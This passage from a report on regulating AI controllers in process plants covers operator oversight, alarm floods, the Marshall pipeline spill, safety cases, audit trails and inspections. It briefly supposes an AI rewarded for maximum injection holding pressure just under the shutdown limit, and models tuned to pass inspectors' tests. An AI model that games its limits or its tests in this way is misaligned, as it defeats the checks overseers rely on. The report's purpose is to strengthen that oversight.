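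- *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users valued explanations but accepted no more advice and felt no more confident. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the schedule itself.

The nurse-scheduling result matters for control rooms because an operator reading about a forecast may not be watching the pressure. A company should therefore measure how often operators catch the AI's mistakes with and without the explanation. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* shows why the test must include bad explanations. In a simulated chocolate factory, highlights on the images made people faster, but the effect on their errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and the highlights were.

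### Readable models or tested performance?

Some people argue that high-stakes systems should use only models that engineers can read. An explanation added to an opaque network simplifies how the network works, so it may not match what the network does in an emergency. With a readable controller, engineers can check the actual formula that controls the valve. They can also find a dangerous weight before it causes an accident, whereas most explanation methods cover one decision at a time.

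The opposing view is that people already rely on many things they can't fully explain, so a system should be judged by how often it fails. If an opaque detector caught more kicks than any readable rule, without more false alarms, rejecting it could lead to deaths. Markussen and colleagues give this view some support, arguing that when operators have to notice for themselves that something is wrong, insight into the process is usually far more valuable than insight into the algorithm. But an operator in an emergency has different needs from a regulator deciding whether to allow the system.

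The case for relying on tested performance is strongest where a company can collect plenty of representative results, as it can for steam use or the accuracy of hourly forecasts. It is much weaker for rare emergencies, which provide too few results. A readable model needs tests too, because even a simple rule can fail when its pressure signal is wrong, as happened with the pressure regulators in the Merrimack Valley. But engineers can work out in advance how a readable rule will respond to a false reading.

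For the example vessel, this favours using readable rules for the shutdown and for the limits on the outlet valve, and allowing an opaque controller to act only within those rules. To detect kicks, the company could add a network's warnings to the existing rules, since a readable rule may miss patterns that a network can find.

A control system can also learn while staying readable. Many chemical plants follow operating recipes, which are sequences of steps that people write and simple controllers carry out. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve the numbers in a recipe while keeping its structure. The paper reports that this needs much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning and handles limits better. Engineers can review the new numbers before the plant uses them.

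A regulator could reasonably ask a company to try something like this first, and to show what an opaque controller would add. In the Darmstadt heating network, the learned controller cost slightly more to run than the rules it replaced, so the company would have given up a readable controller for almost no benefit.

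## Operators supervising AI during an emergency

Even a controller that engineers can read may do the wrong thing. Bergh writes that Havtil has observed companies assuming that people will always intervene if the AI fails. An operator's ability to intervene depends on how much time they have and whether they can tell that something is wrong.

### Five minutes on the example vessel

When the outlet valve on the example vessel sticks, the pressure rises by 2 bar a minute, so the operator has five minutes between the alarm at 90 bar and the shutdown at 100 bar. The table breaks down those five minutes for an operator who can cut the inflow from the control room and for one who must send a colleague to turn a valve by hand. The times are illustrative.

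| Stage | From the control room (minutes) | By hand in the plant (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: notice the alarm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagnosis: work out that the outlet is stuck | 2 | 2 |
| Decision: choose to cut the inflow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action: operate the valve | 0.5 | 3 |
| Plant response: the pressure stops rising | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 6.5 |
| Result | Pressure peaks at 98 bar | Shutdown trips first |

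The first operator has only a minute to spare. If the diagnosis took three and a half minutes, the shutdown would trip first in both cases.

EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines operator response time as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required to prevent the consequences. On the vessel this is four and a half minutes, because the pressure takes the last half-minute to stop rising. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises companies to set alarms early enough for operators to complete a defined response before the situation gets worse. Neither gives a minimum time, so a company has to work one out for each alarm from the fastest rise it can reasonably expect. If the pressure rose by 5 bar a minute, the operator would have two minutes in total, and neither response in the table would be quick enough.

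The operator also has to deal with other alarms. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. At that rate, about five more would sound while the operator was dealing with the vessel.

An AI could help by giving an earlier warning. Honeywell says its system predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies (Payne, 2026, *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*). This would at least double the time available on the vessel, but it may not be possible if a valve sticks suddenly. The pressure takes only five minutes to climb from 80 bar to 90, so a warning five minutes before the alarm would have to come at the moment the valve stuck. A ten-minute warning would require an earlier sign, such as the valve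 starting to respond slowly.

Operators make mistakes even when they have enough time. For a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly on one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim one in 100, but no better.

If a company claims that an alarm and the operator's response to it will fail less than one time in ten when needed, the two count as a safety instrumented system under HSE's guidance for its inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. Supporting software then needs a matching level of integrity. A company that relied on an AI assistant to support such a claim would probably bring the assistant inside the safety function, and would then face the difficulty of showing that a learned model is reliable enough.

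### A kick that the AI does not recognise

Bergh describes a scenario in which an AI is used during drilling to detect kicks, when fluid enters the well, and to carry out a series of commands in response. Its training data contain too few unusual cases, so it fails to classify one combination of readings as a kick and does nothing.

Markussen and colleagues explain that a situation outside an AI's training does not necessarily trigger an alarm, so the crew might see nothing unusual on the AI's display. The crew would then have to detect the kick from the ordinary drilling readings. Fluid entering a well pushes mud out at the top, so more mud comes back than the pumps send down, and the level in the mud tanks rises.

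Suppose the pumps send 2,000 litres of mud a minute down the well and 2,100 come back, so the tanks gain 100 litres a minute. If the tank volume normally varies by 500 litres as the crew moves mud around, nothing looks odd for the first five minutes. A conventional alarm set at a gain of 1,500 litres would sound after 15 minutes. The driller could find out sooner by stopping the pumps and checking whether the well keeps flowing, but would need a reason to suspect a kick. Some kicks are harder to spot because the gas dissolves in oil-based mud and causes little change in volume until it nears the surface.

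A crew that trusts the AI may also watch these readings less closely. Suppose a crew without AI catches 90 kicks out of 100 in time, and an AI catches 95. If the crew kept watching just as carefully, and its mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, both would miss only one kick in 200. If the crew stopped watching, five in 100 would be missed. That is still better than the crew alone, but if the AI caught only 85, the rig would be worse off than with no AI. The one-in-200 figure is also optimistic, because the kicks that confuse an AI are often hard for people to recognise too.

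Markussen and colleagues point out that people have difficulty detecting small deviations, however knowledgeable they are, and that bad data can mislead both the operator and the software at once. A manual override that runs on the same hardware as the AI is not an independent safeguard. The rig crew would therefore need separate flow and tank alarms, and a way to close the blowout preventer without going through the AI's computer.

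### The Marshall oil spill

People also misread pressure alarms when no AI is involved. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes an accident in which control-room staff failed to recognise a burst pipeline for more than 17 hours.

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. By 6:03, software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it had raised its alarm for the largest kind of leak. The analyst responsible for that software blamed column separation, a pocket of vapour in the pipe that can produce similar readings. The software detects no imbalance once the oil stops flowing, so the alarm soon cleared and the operators stopped worrying.

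The next shift restarted the line at about 4:04 a.m. and pumped for an hour. Leak alarms continued, and the pressure at Marshall stayed close to zero. The company's rules required staff to stop if they could not clear a column separation within ten minutes, but a shift lead relied on an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. The operator said the line either had drained or was leaking. Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,000 gallons since the restart.

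At 7:20 the staff restarted the line again and ran it for half an hour. They learned of the rupture only at 11:17, when a gas company worker phoned to report oil on the ground, and they began closing valves within five minutes. About 683,000 of the 843,000 gallons that escaped had been pumped during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

The staff had some reason to suspect a vapour pocket, known as column separation. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the line had experienced three column separations in the previous 12 months, and quotes a pipeline expert's estimate that 99 leak alarms in 100 are false. But column separation is unlikely around Marshall because the land is fairly flat. The NTSB found that the operators had not first checked the elevation or the line's alarm history. For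 part of the first restart, the leak software had the wrong pressures for a closed pumping station, which made its alarms less credible.

The supervisor accepted the analyst's explanation and proposed solution, even though the analyst was not in charge. An AI assistant could easily gain the same influence. Markussen and colleagues warn that the realistic language of a large language model can make people more inclined to agree with its plans than to question them.

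The software had already detected the leak, so more accurate detection would not necessarily have prevented the restarts. The staff also had a suitable rule. The company had adopted its ten-minute limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, where staff made the same mistake and pumped oil into a broken line for more than an hour (The Tyee, 2012). A simple timer could have enforced the limit. Assuming a steady pumping rate, the pumps would have added about 150,000 gallons instead of 683,000 if they had stopped after ten minutes on both restarts.

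### Experiments in a simulated control room

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested operator support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had AI advice as well.

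The analysis covered 87 people, each of whom dealt with three faults. Two threatened the pressure in a methanol tank. In the third, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating.

Filtering the alarms helped mainly during the flood, when participants made fewer errors and kept the reactor under control for longer. It made little difference during the two tank faults. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, so one or two could have looked significant by chance. Seven looked significant, and five of those came from the flood. Putting procedures on screen shortened the response to the simplest fault but had no clear benefit during the flood.

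In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used the same simulator to compare 47 people working with or without AI advice. The AI detected abnormal conditions, recommended a procedure and suggested specific control settings. People with the AI responded faster, followed the operating procedures more accurately and reported less workload, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

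The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, which is how well people understood what was happening and what might happen next. The paper's abstract reports an increase, but the paper's comparison of the two groups shows a decrease. Eye tracking showed that participants in the AI group looked more at the AI's suggestion and less at the procedure. Abbas and colleagues warn of over-reliance, which would be a serious problem if the advice were wrong.

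The experiment treated the AI's suggestions as ideal throughout, so the study provides good evidence that correct advice saves time, but none about how often operators would follow incorrect advice. They may be especially likely to do so in emergencies. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites earlier research that links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations.

Each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes, so the experiment also could not test how well people take over after months of uneventful monitoring. According to research summarised by Markussen and colleagues, people who no longer take part in decisions become less alert and tend to assume the system is right. When the automation fails, they suddenly face a heavy workload without knowing the state of the plant. Markussen and colleagues describe such operators as trained "button pushers", but give no figures for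 how much slower or less accurate these operators are. A company could measure the effect by introducing an unannounced fault in a simulator after a long, quiet shift, with the AI giving wrong advice in some runs and none in others.

### Loss of skill

Operators can also lose the ability to run a plant by hand. Suppose the pressure in the example vessel rises toward 90 bar ten times a year and five crews share the shifts. Each crew then deals with two of these events a year. If an AI resolves nine of the ten, each crew deals with one every five years. That one will probably be the most difficult, because the AI could not resolve it.

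The Marshall staff similarly lacked experience. Few had ever dealt with a rupture, and most had encountered leaks mainly in annual simulator exercises. They trained individually, with instructors playing their colleagues. The NTSB recommended that the company train control-room staff as teams twice a year. In a plant with AI, these drills should include operating without it.

People in other industries expect the same problem. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) found that people in shipping were generally open to AI advice but concerned about over-reliance, distraction and loss of expertise. These opinions do not show how much skill operators lose.

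A British project called ThinkSHARP is studying how AI changes mental work in process industries and critical infrastructure. HSE (2026) invited engineering and safety professionals to complete a survey for it by 17 April 2026. The project does not appear to have published results yet. A survey can show how people say they use AI, but testing whether they notice its mistakes would take an experiment.

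### Sorting alarms and recommending procedures

The alarm-filtering results give some support for using AI to sort alarms, although the filter in that experiment was not part of the AI support. Training the sorter on past alarms adds a risk. At Marshall, staff were used to harmless leak alarms during startups and shutdowns. A model trained on records of such alarms could learn to rank leak alarms low in those conditions, and a real one would then appear near the bottom of the list.

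HSE refers to industry guidance under which safety-related alarms have the highest priority and stay visible while they are active. On the example vessel, an AI could move less urgent messages down the list but should not be able to hide or downgrade the 90-bar alarm, and a fixed rule can enforce this limit.

A system that recommends procedures is useful when operators would take too long to find the right one. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that identified the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. In the Merrimack Valley, where a manager had to ask engineers which valves to close, a similar tool might have saved time.

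But the guidance HSE refers to also calls for a written response to each safety-related alarm that is simple, obvious and always the same, so that operators can learn it in advance. An AI that adapts its instructions to current conditions conflicts with this. One solution is to let the AI choose among approved procedures but not change their steps, and to have it show the readings behind its choice. The operator can then check the choice against the plant's condition, and drills remain relevant.

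### Approval, veto and review

A person can supervise an AI by approving each action before it happens, by having the chance to veto it, or by reviewing it afterwards. The main difference between approval and a veto is that if the person does not respond, the AI does nothing under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. A regulator can therefore begin by asking which of these outcomes would be safer.

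| Time available | Example | Suitable oversight | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Closing the vessel's inlet at 100 bar | Testing beforehand and review afterwards | The inlet closes |
| Minutes | Cutting the vessel's inflow at 92 bar | Veto | The inflow falls |
| Minutes or hours | Restarting a pipeline after a leak alarm | Approval | The line stays shut |
| Months | Raising the injection rate at a carbon dioxide store | Approval after separate analysis | The rate stays the same |

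Requiring approval for an urgent protective action can cancel out the benefit of the AI. If the drilling crew fails to respond correctly to one kick in ten, and the AI cannot close the well without the crew's approval, at least ten kicks in 100 go unanswered. If the AI misses five kicks in 100 and the crew has stopped looking for kicks itself, those five also go unanswered, and the total rises to between 14 and 15. A clear prompt from the AI might make the crew more reliable, but the company would have to demonstrate this.

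Human approval works much better for slow decisions. A storage operator with weeks to consider a higher injection rate can run a conventional simulator and compare its results with the AI's, as Markussen and colleagues suggest for advisory systems. Engineers can still fall into approving the AI's recommendations without scrutiny, so they should record their own estimate before they see the AI's.

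An operator with a veto over an AI's action needs enough time to understand that action. On the example vessel, the AI could announce at 90 bar that it will cut the inflow in one minute. If the operator is busy or absent, the AI makes the cut at 92 bar, well before the shutdown. An operator who knows that a colleague has just freed the outlet valve can cancel the cut and keep the plant running.

But operators who misdiagnose a problem can veto a stop that is needed. The Marshall staff believed that the leak alarms were false, so they might well have cancelled an automatic stop. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a separate reading that supports the veto and by making the veto expire after a few minutes. Operators should not be able to veto the shutdown at 100 bar.

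Bergh calls for both real-time oversight and review after decisions. Review can't prevent the first accident, but when an AI acts within seconds, a person can examine an individual decision only afterwards. Reviewers also need to look for events in which the AI did nothing. If it fails to recognise a kick, its records may contain no decision to examine, and reviewers can find what it missed only in the drilling readings.

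Abbas and colleagues also propose having AI supervise the operators. They trained a model on process data and operators' actions to predict which participants would fail, and report 95.8% accuracy. Such a system could give a struggling operator more help or, with permission, take over the recovery. A false alarm could interrupt someone who was handling the emergency well, so the false alarm rate would matter as much as the accuracy.

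### When automatic action is safer

Waiting for a person can be the more dangerous choice. By HSE's figures, a typical operator fails on one demand in ten. The shutdown function calculated earlier for the example vessel has a PFD of 0.0033, so it fails on about one in 300. The shutdown is also much faster. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, lists typical closing times for shutdown valves of half a second to two seconds per inch of valve size. A ten-inch valve would close in 5 to 20 seconds, and the vessel's pressure would rise by less than 1 bar in that time.

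Automation can also leave people with fewer things to do at once. Abbas and colleagues describe a framework by Kang and Lee (2022) for the first stage of a nuclear emergency, which used rules written in advance and reduced the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests. Its developers acknowledged that it covered only this early stage and still needed rigorous checking.

Neither example needs a learned model. If a company adds one to detect dangers that no single reading reveals, people may have no independent way to notice its mistakes. Markussen and colleagues suggest that adding AI to a control system could therefore require a company to replace a manual shutdown with an automatic one that uses more sensors and more advanced logic.

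The main objection to automatic action is that stopping a process can do harm, as with chemical reactions that have to run to completion. An operator may also know something the sensors do not detect, for example that a technician is testing a gauge. Bergh concludes that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them. This is sensible for advice and slow decisions, but plants already let simple automatic functions shut equipment down without human approval.

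Unlike a shutdown, a restart can usually wait for checks, and a mistaken restart can make the accident much worse. HSE advises that automatic trips should not reset themselves without good justification. For a pipeline like the one at Marshall, this favours stopping the pumps by rule but requiring a person to approve the restart, preferably someone who did not make the original diagnosis.

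## Safety cases, records and inspection

Regulators are rarely present when an operator accepts an AI's advice or vetoes its action, so they depend on the argument a company makes before it switches the system on, the records it keeps afterwards, and what inspectors find when they visit.

### A safety case for an injection controller

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recently worked with companies on mock safety cases for AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) outlines a case with three main claims: the company has defined the system's requirements well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them.

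Suppose a company wants an AI to set the injection rate at a carbon dioxide storage site. The pressure at the bottom of the well must not exceed 200 bar, and fixed logic separate from the AI stops injection at 195 bar. The company claims that for the next 12 months the AI can choose any rate up to 100 tonnes an hour without cracking the rock or making a nearby fault slip. The figures are made up, and a real safety case would be much longer.

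| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200-bar limit protects the rock and the fault | Both can withstand the pressures that this limit allows | Rock tests, a trial injection, underground models | Another model fits the same data but has the fault slipping sooner |
| The well stays below 200 bar whatever the AI does | The fixed logic stops injection at 195 bar | Tests of the gauge, logic and valve | The gauge reads too low, or the AI's computer can change the setting |
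| The AI rarely needs this protection | Its forecasts are accurate and it keeps well below 195 bar | Past data kept out of training, and six months of advice only | The tests left out a condition that occurs at the site |
| All of this will stay true | The company controls changes and watches for drift | Logs, calibration records, yearly review | Someone retrains the model or bypasses the shutdown without a review |

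The claim about the well is the easiest to check because checking it does not require understanding the AI. If the gauge never reads more than 3 bar low and the pressure rises by 1 bar while the valve closes, the peak is at most 195 + 3 + 1 = 199 bar. But if an inspector finds a calibration record showing that the gauge read 6 bar low, the peak could be 202 bar, and the claim fails however well the AI has performed.

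The claim about the fault is harder to defend. Pressure spreads through the rock for as long as the well is pressurised, so ten years at 194 bar could affect a distant fault more than a brief peak of 205. An AI rewarded for injecting as much as possible would tend to hold the well just below the shutdown setting, and could make the fault slip without ever breaking the 200-bar limit. Menke and colleagues add that pressure from neighbouring projects can overlap, so another company's injection could also invalidate the claim. The operator might cap the total amount injected and agree to review the limit whenever a neighbouring project starts.

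A regulator also has good reason to ask for a second team's forecast. Menke and colleagues cite the FluidFlower study, in which several groups predicted the outcome of a laboratory experiment without seeing the results. Each group gave ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time. For most quantities, the groups reported ranges that did not overlap, so at least one range had to be wrong.

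### The decision-readiness checklist

Menke and colleagues propose an eight-point checklist for AI outputs that inform important underground decisions. For the injection controller, the company would have to:

1. Name the decision, such as the maximum injection rate for the coming month.
2. Describe the uncertainty, separating missing knowledge, natural variation and conflicting interpretations, and show how well past forecasts matched events.
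3. State the physical rules the model must obey, such as conservation of mass, and raise an alarm if an output breaks one.
4. State the model's validity domain and detect when conditions fall outside it.
5. Report how the model behaves under stress, for example when a sensor stops working.
6. Keep a trail from every output back to the data, the model version and the people who approved it.
7. Decide who can override the model, and what cautious fallback applies if it gives no answer.
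8. Document how an output leads to an action, such as a change in the permitted rate.

Menke and colleagues propose the checklist but present no trial of it at a real site. The checklist has no pass marks, so two reviewers could disagree about how much stress testing is enough. It also leaves out whether the shutdown is independent of the AI and whether an attacker could reach either. A company could use it to organise the evidence about the model, but would need the rest of the safety case to cover the equipment around the model.

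### An audit trail for slow decisions

An audit trail lets someone trace a decision back to the evidence behind it. In Menke and colleagues' example, new pressure readings at a carbon dioxide store exceed the range the operator's underground models predicted. The operator must decide whether to carry on, inject less, take more measurements or switch to a fallback procedure.

The operator first archives the raw readings, with instrument details, so that nobody can alter them. An analyst logs any readings they reject, with reasons. The operator then saves the models as they were before the new data, along with their predictions. Software adjusts the models to fit the readings, and the audit trail includes the settings and software versions needed to repeat the calculation.

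The operator next checks whether the earlier predictions were overconfident, then recalculates the chance of exceeding each limit, such as the pressure limit at the nearest fault, for the current injection rate and for lower ones. Finally, the accountable engineer signs off an action and records the reasons for it, including those for any departure from the model's recommendation.

Saving the predictions first prevents anyone from quietly revising a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The log of rejected readings is just as important, because an analyst at a store could dismiss high readings as a gauge fault and the models would never receive them. Staff at Marshall similarly explained away the signs of a burst pipeline.

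Using language models requires a further record. If a model extracts figures from old well reports, Menke and colleagues want each figure linked to its source passage and verified by a person before anyone uses it.

### What a record must hold

An engineer cannot sign off each decision of a controller that acts every minute, so the system has to record those decisions automatically. The table shows what an investigator would need to reconstruct one decision on the example pressure vessel.

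| Record | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the AI received | 88 bar, normal inflow |
| Model version | Which model made the choice | Version 4, with a code that identifies the exact file |
| Limits in force | What the AI was allowed to do and which protections were working | Ceiling of 98 bar, inlet shutdown bypassed for a test |
| Output | What the AI asked for and what reached the valve | AI: 30% open; after the safety filter: 50% |
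| Override | Whether a person stepped in, and why | Operator took manual control at 14:07, suspecting a faulty gauge |
| Outcome | What happened next | Pressure peaked at 91 bar |

If the limits are missing, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the AI or the filter chose the final valve position. If the clock on the AI's computer is 30 seconds behind the control system's, a command can also appear in the log before the reading that prompted it.

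The log should have an entry for every step, including those where the AI changed nothing, so that reviewers can look for dangers it missed. Twenty readings a second at eight bytes each come to about 5 gigabytes a year, which is manageable. An inspector can pick an hour at random, run the saved model on the saved readings and check that it gives the commands in the log. If it doesn't, the company has failed to keep an accurate record of its model, its data or both.

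### An ordinary inspection at Valemon

Regulators can review a company's documents, audit its work on site, watch tests and investigate accidents. A Norwegian audit from March 2026 shows what document reviews and site audits can uncover. It covered the alarms, limits and shutdowns that an AI in the same control room would depend on, although it did not involve AI.

Valemon is an unstaffed gas platform that Equinor runs from a control room in Bergen. Inspectors spent three days on the audit and used about 60 documents, including test histories, alarm logs and work orders. Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026) describes five breaches of the regulations, several of which concern pressure protection or the information operators receive:

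- The valves that protect the inlet separator from excess pressure needed testing twice a year to be reliable enough. Equinor tested them twice a year, but sometimes ten months apart, and measured their response time in only one of the two tests.
- A low-pressure shutdown on the water injection system had been bypassed for several years. The normal pressure had fallen close to the shutdown setting, and the company wanted to avoid frequent stops. Nobody had assessed whether to change the setting or add other protection.
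- Control-room screens still showed connections to Heimdal, a platform that no longer existed. Blocks on safety functions linked to it had been active since 2023.
- The same operators also monitored 11 offshore wind turbines through a separate alarm system. Equinor had not worked out the total number of alarms they had to handle.

The uneven testing raises the PFD, because a hidden failure lasts until the next test and the PFD therefore depends on the average time since the last one. With tests every six months that average is 3 months, but with gaps of ten months and two it is (10² + 2²) / (2 × 12), or about 4.3 months. If the example vessel's inlet valve were tested on the uneven schedule, its PFD would rise from about 0.0011 to 0.0016, even though the records would correctly show two tests a year.

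An AI could make some of these problems worse. Equinor's safety strategy listed an outdated operating pressure for the separator, and a language model that answered operators' questions from that document would repeat the error. A safety case that relied on the bypassed shutdown would have been wrong for years. Havtil (2026) gave Equinor until 19 June to explain how it would correct the breaches.

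Other audits raise doubts about the independence of safety systems, which many arguments for AI depend on. At Equinor's Fram Sør project, Havtil (2026) found that the process safety system was not sufficiently independent of the process control system. At the Brage field, Havtil identified possible weaknesses in the independence of the emergency shutdown. An inspector should therefore check how the computers are actually connected before accepting that an AI cannot affect the shutdown.

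Watching a test is especially useful with a learned model, because its developers may have trained it on the cases they later show inspectors. An inspector could bring pressure records that the developers have never seen and compare the model's commands with what experienced operators would do. After an accident, investigators can also rerun the model with changed inputs to see whether its commands would have been different, provided the company has kept the exact model.

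### What the British nuclear sandbox found

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before anyone applies for approval. The first British nuclear sandbox on AI covered a robotic glovebox and the use of AI to support or challenge claims about structural strength, according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023). A second sandbox, made up of workshops with four nuclear companies, HSE and other regulators, ran for seven months until March 2026.

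The participants examined AI that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds and AI that helps to sort and characterise radioactive waste. Every model was to be trained on labelled examples and then kept unchanged. None of them controlled pressure, but some questions from the weld project also apply to an AI that monitors for pressure emergencies.

One model would find defects and another would decide which were serious. A specialist would review every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The target was to detect 90% of serious defects, shown with 95% confidence, which requires testing the models on at least 29 defective welds without a miss. ONR notes that defective welds can be scarce because most welds are good. The models had been trained and tested without any images of normal welds, so the tests could not measure their false alarm rate.

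Sampling may not catch what the AI misses either. Suppose 10 welds in 1,000 have serious defects and the AI finds nine. The tenth is among about 990 cleared images, and a specialist who checks a random 5% of them has only a 5% chance of seeing it. A company that reviewed a similar sample of a pressure controller's quiet hours would have the same problem.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said their safety would depend on the detailed design. This finding is not an approval, and a separate team would assess any real application. The finding also gives little support to AI that operates valves. An April 2026 research paper, which ONR commissioned and cites, found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that AI could still be useful in many nuclear applications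 alongside conventional technology.

Less is public about AI in process plants. HSE lists a completed study of AI in process safety at major-hazard sites, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, but gives no findings. The study is probably SAFEHAZ, a project by HSE's science centre and an organisation called Emlyn Square. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists SAFEHAZ among 20 projects that won grants of up to £200,000. No SAFEHAZ results appear to be public yet.

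### When the model changes

An approval applies to the system the regulator examined. If the company retrains the model a month later, the test results, the proofs and the months of good service all apply to the old version.

The simplest answer is to freeze the model and treat any change as a new application. The evidence then applies to one version, and investigators know which one to examine. But conditions at the plant can still change, and ONR warns that unplanned changes, such as a shift in the incoming data, can also invalidate earlier evidence. Freezing the model also delays corrections. If a company discovers that its model misses emergencies on cold days, it may have to run the faulty version, or none, until the regulator has reviewed the fix.

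A complete freeze is hardly possible for carbon dioxide storage because, as Menke and colleagues point out, regulations already require operators to update their models periodically. The regulator can't approve one fixed set of underground models for decades, but it can approve the procedure for updating them.

A pre-agreed change plan extends this idea to the AI. The company and the regulator decide in advance which changes the company may make, which tests a new version must pass and when to return to the old one. Makers of medical devices in the United States can already have such a plan authorised along with the device. ONR does not go that far, but it does say that not every change needs complete revalidation and recommends assessing each one by what it could affect. A plan for the injection controller might look like this:

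| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Add new pressure readings using the approved procedure | Record the update and check the forecasts |
| Retrain the AI with the same inputs and limits | Pass the agreed tests, run as an adviser for a month, then notify the regulator |
| Add an input, widen the range of rates or change the 195-bar setting | Apply for a new approval |

Small permitted changes can add up. Suppose the plan accepts a new version if its recommended rates are within 2% of the previous version's. Ten 2% increases in a row could then raise the rates by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). The plan should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the regulator originally approved.

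Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and developers independently train and test 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company should record its failed attempts, and an independent assessor should keep some test cases that the developers never see.

For a fast controller or anything inside a safety function, a frozen model is probably better, because an error can do harm before anyone reviews it. A change plan suits slow forecasts, where people can compare the old and new versions for weeks. In both cases the company can start with tight restrictions and relax them as evidence builds, which ONR also suggests for early operation.

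### What regulators struggle to find out

Assessing an AI controller takes knowledge of both machine learning and the plant, and few people have both. ONR says companies and regulators need this combination, and in ONR (2026) it announced further training for its inspectors. According to draft minutes published in HSE (2026), the board heard in January 2026 that HSE's practice of combining inspectors with scientists and policy staff enables inspectors to assess risks competently where companies use AI. The minutes record this only as a general assurance.

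Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, report that in audits and meetings they met developers and managers who did not know that new technology must be qualified before use. User representatives sometimes joined projects late or concentrated on normal operation, and companies frequently left out the workers' safety delegates. Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew a lot about major accidents. An inspector can learn a lot by asking the project team to describe the worst accident their system could contribute to.

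A supplier may regard its model and training data as trade secrets, and ONR expects disputes over intellectual property when operators ask for evidence. The operator remains legally responsible even if it can't see inside the product. An inspector doesn't always need a copy of the model, since the supplier can run the inspector's test cases while the inspector watches. But this won't reveal a gap in the training data unless one of the cases falls into it. If a supplier refuses both access and testing, the operator has little basis for a safety case and should probably buy a different product.

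Regulators also hear too little about failures. Norway has tracked near misses and other warning events offshore since 1999, and Lootz and colleagues say learning from incidents has helped reduce risk. They write that with AI, "incidents are not reported, investigated and studied". Chambers and colleagues had to rely partly on an anonymous survey just to learn where British companies use AI.

Deciding what counts as an AI incident is part of the difficulty. An explosion is reportable whatever caused it. It is less clear whether a company should report a dangerous valve command that the safety filter corrected, when nobody was hurt and the vessel stayed below its limit. If the filter makes one correction an hour, reporting each one would produce 8,760 reports a year, and the important ones would be hard to find. A workable rule might require companies to send monthly totals of corrections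 and to report individually any case where an AI error led to a shutdown, the AI missed a danger that another alarm detected, or an unapproved version was running.

HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on changing its rules for reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences, but it did not mention AI incidents in its announcement. The UK AI Security Institute has funded work at the University of Nottingham on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them.

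### The risk that a safety case becomes paperwork

Critics can object that approval of a safety case depends more on good writing than on safe engineering. The company seeking approval chooses the argument and collects the evidence, and a busy regulator may check only that every section has been filled in. Valemon had a safety strategy, a specification for its safety functions and a risk analysis, yet the shutdown stayed bypassed. The risk analysis dated from 2014, and an internal exemption for excessive alarms, opened in 2023, had been extended several times without new measures to fix the problem.

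AI could make this worse by making documents quicker to produce. Adelard lists writing safety cases among the possible uses of generative AI in the nuclear industry, and a quarter of the uses in HSE's survey already involved producing health and safety documents. A language model might write a fluent 300-page safety case in an afternoon, but the regulator would still need weeks to check it.

Havtil found many of the faults at Valemon by comparing what the documents required with what had happened. The specification required two valve tests a year to reach a stated reliability, and the test history included dates. Without the specification, the inspectors would have had no requirement to judge a ten-month gap against.

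This defence works only if the safety case contains claims that evidence could disprove. A company can help by recording in advance what would disprove each claim, paying someone outside the project to look for it, and having software flag expired evidence, such as an overdue valve test. For the injection controller, "the gauge is never more than 3 bar low" is a useful claim because an inspector can look up the last calibration in a few minutes, whereas nobody could say which record would disprove "the AI is robust".

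## Public consent and the social licence to operate

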